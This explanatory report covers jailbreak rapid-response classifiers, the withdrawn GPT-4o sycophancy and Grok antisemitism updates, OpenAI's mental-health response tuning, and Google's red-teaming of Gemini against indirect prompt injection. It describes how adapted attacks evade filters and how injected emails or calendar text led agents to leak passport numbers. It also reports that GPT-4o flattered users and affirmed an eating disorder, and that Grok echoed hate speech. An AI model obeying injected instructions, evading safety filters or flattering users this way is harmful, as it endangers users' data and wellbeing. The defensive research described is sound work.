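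| Embedding classifier | Turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then applies a simple statistical classifier | Also lost much of its effect on modified attacks |
| Few-shot classifier | Shows the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request | Less effective than fine-tuning, but held up better on modified attacks than text patterns did |
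| Defensive suffix | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the request | Sometimes did better on modified attacks, but gained little from extra variants |

Text patterns are attractive in an emergency because staff can read them and check what they block. Patterns based on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of known attacks by a factor of more than 15. But a pattern matches particular wording, which is the easiest thing for an attacker to change.

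### What the benchmark found

RapidResponseBench contains six published attack strategies, some of which use a single message and others a whole conversation. The defences could learn from a known form of each strategy but not from its modified form, which simulates an attacker adapting. Training and test attacks had different harmful goals, so a defence could not do well by memorising the goals. Peng and colleagues tested the defences on GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct and averaged the results.

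With one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning a classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for known forms of the attacks and by 93.6% for modified forms. If 500 of 1,000 attempts had succeeded before the update, about 2 would succeed afterwards using known forms, and about 32 using modified forms.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but this result overstates how well the method avoids them. The harmless requests used in training and testing both came from WildChat, which the original Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned what WildChat requests look like.

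The modified attacks were also easier to block than those of a real attacker, who could experiment on the updated classifier. The update makes an attack slower and more conspicuous but does not rule it out, so the developer has to be ready to update the classifier again.

Generating more variants greatly reduced attack success. With no variants, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after fine-tuning, averaged over known and modified forms. With 1,000 attempts to write variants of each strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. Using a better model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest to the strongest model, among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, cut attack success by about 40%, though not steadily.

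In the run without variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed attacks so that the classifier trained on just as many examples. The gain therefore came from the variety of the examples. A modestly capable model can supply that variety, since each variant only has to differ from the others and roughly preserve the attack's strategy. For a developer in a hurry, it makes more sense to generate many variants with a model that is already available than to wait for a better one.

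### How the method reached Anthropic's products

Anthropic was meanwhile developing classifiers that learn from written rules before anyone has reported an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmful and harmless examples based on a set of rules called a constitution, the same kind of document that Anthropic later revised for Fable 5's biology filter. They then translated and reworded these examples and added known styles of attack. One classifier checked requests to the protected model, and another checked its answers as it wrote them and could stop an answer partway. When a new danger appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

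Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and estimate that 183 actively participated. Over more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed.

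The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and increased running costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so they give only indirect evidence about the later version. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to uncover weaknesses and recommended rapid response as one of the defences to use alongside their classifiers.

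Anthropic combined the two in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng and colleagues and adopts their technique of generating variants of observed attacks and retraining the classifier on them.

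Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test than the benchmark. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the human attacks on the earlier prototype and split them by date. It generated variants from the first half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the second half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. The result is good evidence that the method generalises to what attackers try next, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to get past a real filter. However, they were attacking the old filter and had no chance to adjust to the new one.

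Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Putting it into production could take days. Anthropic's plan allows 1 to 10 days for such repairs, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new design. Most of the time in a quick repair therefore goes to noticing the attack, deciding what to do and deploying the result safely.

The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless biology, with false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Resetting the threshold on general traffic would not necessarily reveal this, because biology is a small part of that traffic, so a filter can get worse for biologists while its overall refusal rate stays the same. Anthropic proposed generating more examples of harmless advanced biology, much as it did for Fable 5 a year later.

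### The 2026 redesign

Further testing uncovered two classes of attack that could get past separate classifiers for requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier to select which conversations it should check. In the final version, a probe does this first check, as in Fable 5.1's cyber filter, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

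The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
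| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Running cost fell enough to determine whether a company can afford such a filter. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 work, which overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. All these figures include correct refusals.

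The trend in robustness is encouraging but rests on few findings. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. With a single finding, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above the rate measured for the oldest system. The comparison is also imperfect because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

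No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The bounty programme for the two-stage system without a probe had also found none, but expert testers outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

### When a fast repair is fast enough

Rapid response only begins once the developer has noticed an attack. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic uses classifiers that are too slow for live use to examine conversations afterwards, and outside contractors watch public forums and black markets. In 2025 the company also offered $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks concerning weapons of mass destruction. Rewards and forum searches work best for attacks that people want to publicise or sell. If someone finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, the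 monitoring classifiers may be the only way to detect it, and they can make mistakes.

Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before anyone else looking for it. Results from its public challenge with an earlier version suggest that few people can. Of 339 participants who got past the filter on the first question, only four answered all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. That much work would deter a casual user more than a determined group. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), attackers can also tamper with the stream of training examples.

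The repair also has to arrive before much harm is done. If public jailbreaks appear one at a time, the share of days on which one is available is roughly

share of days exposed = days from publication to repair ÷ average days between new jailbreaks

In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective public universal jailbreaks to be available at most 10 to 20% of the time, though it did not measure this. If each one takes five days to repair, new ones must appear no more often than every 25 to 50 days to stay within that limit. Peng and colleagues offered rapid response as an alternative to the search for a strong initial filter, but it cannot replace one, because if new jailbreaks appeared every five days, a five-day repair would leave the model exposed all the time.

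Finally, rapid response is adequate only if a single successful attack can't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix within days would interrupt the work. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a user quickly obtains a complete plan and can carry it out without further help. Peng and colleagues likewise say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where one harmful output can directly cause substantial damage. The same applies to agents, since retraining a filter the next day won't restore a company's database that an attacker tricked an agent into deleting.

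### The case against endless patching

Some researchers take software security's long history of reactive repair as a warning. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, describe jailbreak repairs as bandaids that block one method of attack and leave similar ones open. Their main concern is that bloggers can find and maintain working jailbreaks, whereas a defence takes substantial effort and often fails against other types of attack. By their account, one simple phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

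Williams-King and colleagues draw their closest comparison with memory errors, in which a program reads or changes parts of memory that it should not touch. These errors make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Decades of defences for C and C++ programs have not ended the problem, but programmers can avoid most of it by using a language such as Rust, whose rules prevent these errors. Williams-King and colleagues want AI developers to look for similar solutions. They say the underlying fault is the lack of a firm boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's text. Developers now try to contain this fault with repeated training against prompt injection. The researchers expect attackers to keep winning until somebody finds a more principled defence.

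Anthropic replies that the benefits of repairs can accumulate. It found that training a classifier against some kinds of jailbreak also helped against kinds the classifier had not seen, so it expects its filters to become more robust over time. The 93.6% reduction for modified attacks and the test on later red-teaming data both support this, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that each repair stops only one trick. Anthropic still expects some future attacks to get around retraining entirely.

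Language models also have no equivalent of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. A compiler can check for memory errors because they have an exact definition, but whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning and on what the user intends to do. Even in ordinary software, memory-safe languages have existed for decades without ending patching, because older programs are still in use and their owners still have to repair them. Similarly, a developer would be reckless to leave a known jailbreak open in a deployed model while waiting for a better architecture.

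The objection is stronger as an argument about where to spend money. A company that can retrain a filter in an afternoon may keep retraining when it should replace the filter. Cunningham and colleagues replaced theirs with a new design that made two classes of attack harder but did not rule them out.

The published times do not yet show that successful attacks are taking longer and longer to find, as would be expected if repairs add up. Against the oldest system in the 2026 comparison, the four attacks that got all eight questions answered took 27 hours on average to find. The only such attack on the single combined classifier took 100 hours, but the one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours and got fewer questions answered. The systems also differ in design, and there were very few attacks on each. Discovery times for one filter, before and after each of a long series of repairs,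 would be better evidence than the analogy with software.

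## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: updates that had to be withdrawn

Anthropic made its repairs in response to people trying to get past a safeguard, but in two incidents in 2025 the developer's own update caused the problem. OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off its chatbot Grok after a change to the model's instructions led it to praise Hitler on the social network X, where it replies to users in public.

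### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, using the procedure described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After fine-tuning, the company applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

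OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They involved memory, fresher data and user feedback, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes also reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

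A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have the rest, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when

0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) > 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w), which is the same as w < 4/7

Training favours honesty when the main signal has 80% of the weight and flattery when it has 50%, although nobody has decided to reward flattery. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for each change separately. OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback in its first, shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

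The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance.

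OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But ratings had also helped to train the model, and a model that has learned to please raters tends to score well with them whether it is more useful or only more agreeable. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely, but it would not have revealed the fault.

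Some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model before launch reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody specifically flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers, and it launched the update. A company that held back every update a few testers disliked would release very little, but these testers were judging something the other checks did not cover, so their doubts were a good reason to design a test for it before launch.

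### A new prompt, then the old model

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because its engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

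The prompt change bought time, but it left in place the weights that had learned to flatter. Only the rollback removed them.

Staff monitored the update closely over a weekend, but only after everyone had received it. Holding the release at 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users for those two days would have limited exposure to about 5 million people. Such a pause helps only if staff look at something other than ratings, because the A/B test was also a small release and its ratings were misleading.

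OpenAI then changed its release rules. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination (confidently stating false things), deception and unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and describe their known limitations, because it had not announced the April one. The programmer Willison (2025), who had found the first post-mortem thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

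### Grok: sixteen hours of old instructions

xAI published its explanation on X, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code that ran before the model added a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running experiments that included removing parts of Grok's instructions, and they blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained,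 including hate speech. An instruction to match a user's tone would do little harm in a private chat about cooking, but on X it let extremists steer Grok's public replies.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the updated Grok called itself "MechaHitler", repeated stereotypes about Jews after remarking on a Jewish surname, and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with Jewish people. Users also prompted it to write violent rape narratives. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI deleted posts, removed the old code, restructured the surrounding system and published a new system prompt.

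NPR had meanwhile linked the posts to a different cause, an instruction in Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI had added this line shortly before the incident and removed it on 8 July. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok "easily falsified". Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting.

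The two explanations are compatible, because both instructions could have pushed Grok the same way. xAI removed both, so the later improvement does not show which mattered more. xAI's experiments might show this, but it published only its conclusions and not the results. Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" line did not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published. This fits xAI's account that the text came from separate code, but it also means outsiders could not have spotted it. xAI had begun publishing its prompts only in May, after blaming an unauthorised change for Grok's repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Staff updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

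### A fault in the weights and a fault in the instructions

System prompts can be changed quickly, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI pointed out to Fortune (2025). That makes them useful for repairs, but it also makes it easy to break a product. xAI's change went wrong overnight without changing the model's weights, so no test of the model alone could have caught it. A developer has to test the complete product, and test it again whenever someone edits code that can add text to the prompt.

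The repairs also differed, because xAI could delete the offending text from Grok's prompt without changing the model. OpenAI could counteract GPT-4o's flattery with a prompt, but had to replace the weights to remove the cause. GPT-4o's fault was also harder to notice, because it occurred in private conversations with people who often enjoyed it. Grok's posts were public, and xAI's staff were investigating by the next morning.

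The boundary is less clear in practice, because developers also use prompts to compensate for faults in the weights. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, a week after the incident. It did so because the model, when asked what it thought, sometimes inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched X for Musk's opinions.

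### Conversations about distress

OpenAI also learned from the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, a use the company had not made a focus of its safety work. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to each type of sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions and policies. More than 170 clinicians contributed, and their tasks included writing ideal answers and rating different models' answers. OpenAI used the guides both to train the model and to measure its behaviour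 before and after release. When a user describes a delusion, for example, the model should acknowledge the fear without confirming the belief, and suggest people who can help.

The company measured the update in three ways.

| Area | Fewer unsatisfactory answers in real traffic | Fewer unsatisfactory answers according to clinicians | Satisfactory answers in automated tests, August and October versions |
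|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The real-traffic figure for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

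The automated scores are the most impressive results but probably the least informative. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also graded the answers against the same guides it used to train the new version. The clinicians' ratings are a better check on whether the answers meet professional standards. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers and found a substantial improvement, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random between "desirable" and "undesirable".

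For real traffic, OpenAI reported the reduction but not the rates before and after it. A 65% fall could mean that unsatisfactory answers went from 20% to 7% of these conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%. The difference matters because many people have these conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 500 million weekly users, the figure from that spring, that would be 750,000 people. The company warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

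OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also compares the model before and after the update on other tests. Most scores improved, but on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand factual questions, the share of false answers rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, the increase is probably not due to chance.

### What happened to the gains

The next version lost part of the improvement within six weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October version, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. OpenAI called both changes slight, but the share of unsatisfactory answers about doubled on the first test and roughly quadrupled on the second. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version on both tests and resisted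 jailbreaks much better than the October version.

The scores are not very stable. The August version scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in the October document and 68.8% in the November one. OpenAI had said the new tests might change, so it is safer to compare scores within one document than between two.

Measurements from real use did not show whether GPT-5.1 was worse, because the relevant messages are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 100 in a trial of a million. If the old version answered 10 of every 100 such messages badly and the new version 15, chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI's early measurements suggested slightly better results on mental health and worse results on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

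In 2026 OpenAI moved to harder tests in which a simulated user keeps talking and reacts to what the model writes. In its March report on GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI scored the model at 98.5% on mental health, compared with 83.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant and 100% for GPT-5.2 Instant. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, in both the standard tests and those with simulated users. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm during trials with real users, and planned to investigate the discrepancy.

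These percentages count individual replies. If each reply has a 98.5% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one bad reply. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain bad replies, but those conversations would contain more of them.

Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries to ChatGPT. These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, kept for a limited time and used only for serious concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in internal tests on deliberately difficult conversations, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34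 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT unduly cautious with someone in no danger. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in ordinary chats.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when danger emerged from the context of a conversation.

### How to release an update that can be withdrawn

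The two incidents support using a fairly standard release procedure from software engineering. A developer tests the new version against the one in use, releases it to a small group, waits, and extends the release only if nothing has gone wrong. The developer also keeps the old version ready to run and decides beforehand which results would stop the release. OpenAI had most of these parts in April 2025, including a previous version to return to, but its checks failed because they measured the wrong things and because the company overruled the people who had doubts.

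Comparing a new version with the previous one can also miss a real drop in performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) marks a change from the last production model only when it is statistically significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations where one version passed and the other failed. Suppose that, out of 300 conversations, the new version fails 20 that the old one passed and passes 10 that the old one failed. The score has dropped by more than three percentage points, but 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

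Several such drops can add up. On OpenAI's test for sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable answers was 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 90.8% for GPT-5.2, 84.5% for GPT-5.3 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the last two versions as comparable because the difference between them was not significant. It runs this test on deliberately difficult cases and without its outer filters, so users would see far fewer failures. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. It should also compare new versions with the best earlier one and set a fixed minimum score.

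OpenAI has named the kinds of behaviour that can stop a launch, but it still has not said how large a decline would do so. In October 2025 it added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Weeks later it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which had lower scores on both. Releasing it may have been the right decision, given its better resistance to jailbreaks, but without a threshold outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied its criteria or set them aside.

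### What a rollback takes away

A rollback removes the whole update. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update because of the flattery, it also lost improvements to memory and fresher data, because it had combined all the changes in a single set of weights. It restored the old version and began testing new fixes for sycophancy. Separate releases would make it easier to withdraw one change and keep the rest, though each would need its own tests. If OpenAI is right that the flattery came from the combination of changes, separate releases would not have revealed it early.

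The other objection is that people get used to a model and dislike losing it. This was a small problem in April, because the update had been out for only a few days and most users returned to a version they already knew, but it grows the longer a version stays in use. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI proposed giving users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, because one personality could not suit 500 million people. That helps people who prefer a warmer or drier tone, but it would be a poor answer to sycophancy if one of the choices was a model that agreed with everything.

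By September 2025 OpenAI was also changing sensitive answers without withdrawing a model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would be sent to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month Willison quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who acknowledged strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses and explained that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. Users could therefore keep the model they liked for everything else.

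The switch still changes the model in the middle of an emotional conversation, when a user may mind it most. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked, which is less open than Anthropic's practice of announcing each fallback. In its October guides, OpenAI treats exclusive attachment to the model, at the expense of real relationships, as a sign of harm, so it can't simply give attached users what they want. Keeping the familiar version available may prolong the problem for those users, but removing it suddenly could also cause them distress.

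## Prompt injection in Gemini and ChatGPT's browser agent: repeated rounds of attack and training

GPT-4o and Grok misbehaved because their developers had changed them. In prompt injection, an outsider causes the misbehavior by writing text that the model reads. The attacker doesn't need an account, so the developer may have no account to suspend.

Google and OpenAI have both responded to prompt injection by attacking their own agents, training them on the attacks that worked, and attacking them again. Google published success rates for one such round in 2025. OpenAI described a more ambitious version of the method later that year but gave no rates.

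### Instructions and data in the same text

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces prompt injection to the same weakness that limits system prompts. The model reads everything as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command separately from the form's contents, so the database never runs the contents. Language models still lack the firm boundary that Williams-King and colleagues called for.

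Blocking every instruction in an email would not work either, because ordinary emails often contain instructions. A colleague may ask for a reply to an invitation by Friday, and the user may want the agent to send one. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never writes anything offensive or dangerous could still follow an injected instruction to send an email, because sending an email is a legitimate action.

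### Google's attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, invented thousands of conversations in which a user had revealed a passport number, a social security number or a password-reset code. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained the attacker's text. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini used its email or calendar tool to send the private information to the attacker.

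Three automated attackers, called TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, searched for texts that would achieve this. They were not given the private information in advance, so a good text had to work across many conversations. Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best text each attacker found, measured on conversations that the attacker had not used in its search. A rate of 90% therefore means that a criminal could send the same email to thousands of people and expect it to work in nine in ten conversations like those tested.

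Gemini 2.0 Flash had little resistance to prompt injection without defences. In every scenario, at least one attacker found a text that worked more than 70% of the time, and TAP's success rate was usually close to 100%. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10. The public product had further safeguards around the model, so these rates overstate the danger to its users.

### What changes when the attacker adapts

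The researchers next tried eight defences that did not require changing Gemini's weights. They first reused texts that had worked against the undefended model, and then let the attackers search again with each defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attackers when trying to steal a passport number through the calendar.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
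|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks | Describes prompt injection before Gemini reads the outside text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text and tells Gemini not to trust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after it has read the outside text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
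| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that looks statistically unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini to judge whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Outside-text check | Asks another model whether Gemini's response follows instructions in the outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-request check | Asks another model whether the response makes sense given the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

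Adapting the attacks could make them much more successful. Actor-Critic's success rate against spotlighting, for example, rose from 18.0% to 82.4%. A developer that had tested spotlighting only with Actor-Critic's old texts would have thought it a fairly good defence.

Against two of the filters, the adapted attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the attackers poor feedback without making the system much safer. Since a real attacker can try both kinds of attack, the higher figure in each row is the better measure of how well a defence works. The outside-text check is weak by that measure, even though its lower figure is 14.8%.

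The user-request check did best, probably because the model performing it never sees the attacker's text. If a user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation and Gemini tries to write a passport number into the calendar, the mismatch is obvious. It would be much less obvious if the user had asked the agent to "deal with my calendar". Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the filters probably work better on their simple tests, in which the attacker wants only one extra action, than they would on longer attacks.

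### Training Gemini on the attacks

An outer filter doesn't stop the model from confusing instructions and data, so Google also changed the model's weights. To build the training set for Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues invented varied conversations involving many tools and inserted attacks that had worked. They used these attacks to generate thousands more, much as Peng and colleagues had done to retrain a separate classifier.

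Google then ran the model with the warning in place to generate examples of the right response to each attack. It used the user-request check to help select responses that completed the user's task and ignored the attacker's instruction. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to behave the same way without the warning. Google also applied reinforcement learning.

The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show how far the protection extended to an unfamiliar tool. The table gives the success rates of adapted attacks targeting passport numbers, with no outer defences in place.

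| Tool | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, included in training | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, included in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, left out of training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, left out of training | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, left out of training | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

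Shi and colleagues report an average reduction in attack success of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, which against the calendar was TAP, and the training reduced TAP's success there by only about five points. The largest improvements were against Beam Search, which relies partly on meaningless strings of characters. Gemini 2.5 remained much more vulnerable to TAP and Actor-Critic, which write in ordinary language.

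The new model looked far safer when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing texts that the attackers had developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But one of the attackers still succeeded 94.6% of the time when it adapted to the new model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks. Adaptation may not account for the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%, because the older texts covered more tools and more kinds of private information.

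Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate against the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0 with the warning, so in this scenario the warning helped far more than the training did. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, such as a passport number with an airline. Training could in principle teach the model to distinguish these requests from attacks, which a blanket warning can't do.

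Even 6.2% is high for an attack that is so easy to repeat. At that rate, a criminal who sent the same invitation to 100,000 people whose agents read it would steal data from 6,200 of them. Google's other safeguards should catch some of these attempts, but the test did not measure how many.

The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers, level with other leading models at the time. Such a leaderboard would probably not show whether the model had become too suspicious of harmless instructions in documents.

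These rounds remain necessary even as models improve. Starting in early 2024, Shi and colleagues tested successive versions of Gemini and found that resistance to prompt injection did not improve along with general ability. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Each new model therefore needs its own tests and probably its own training.

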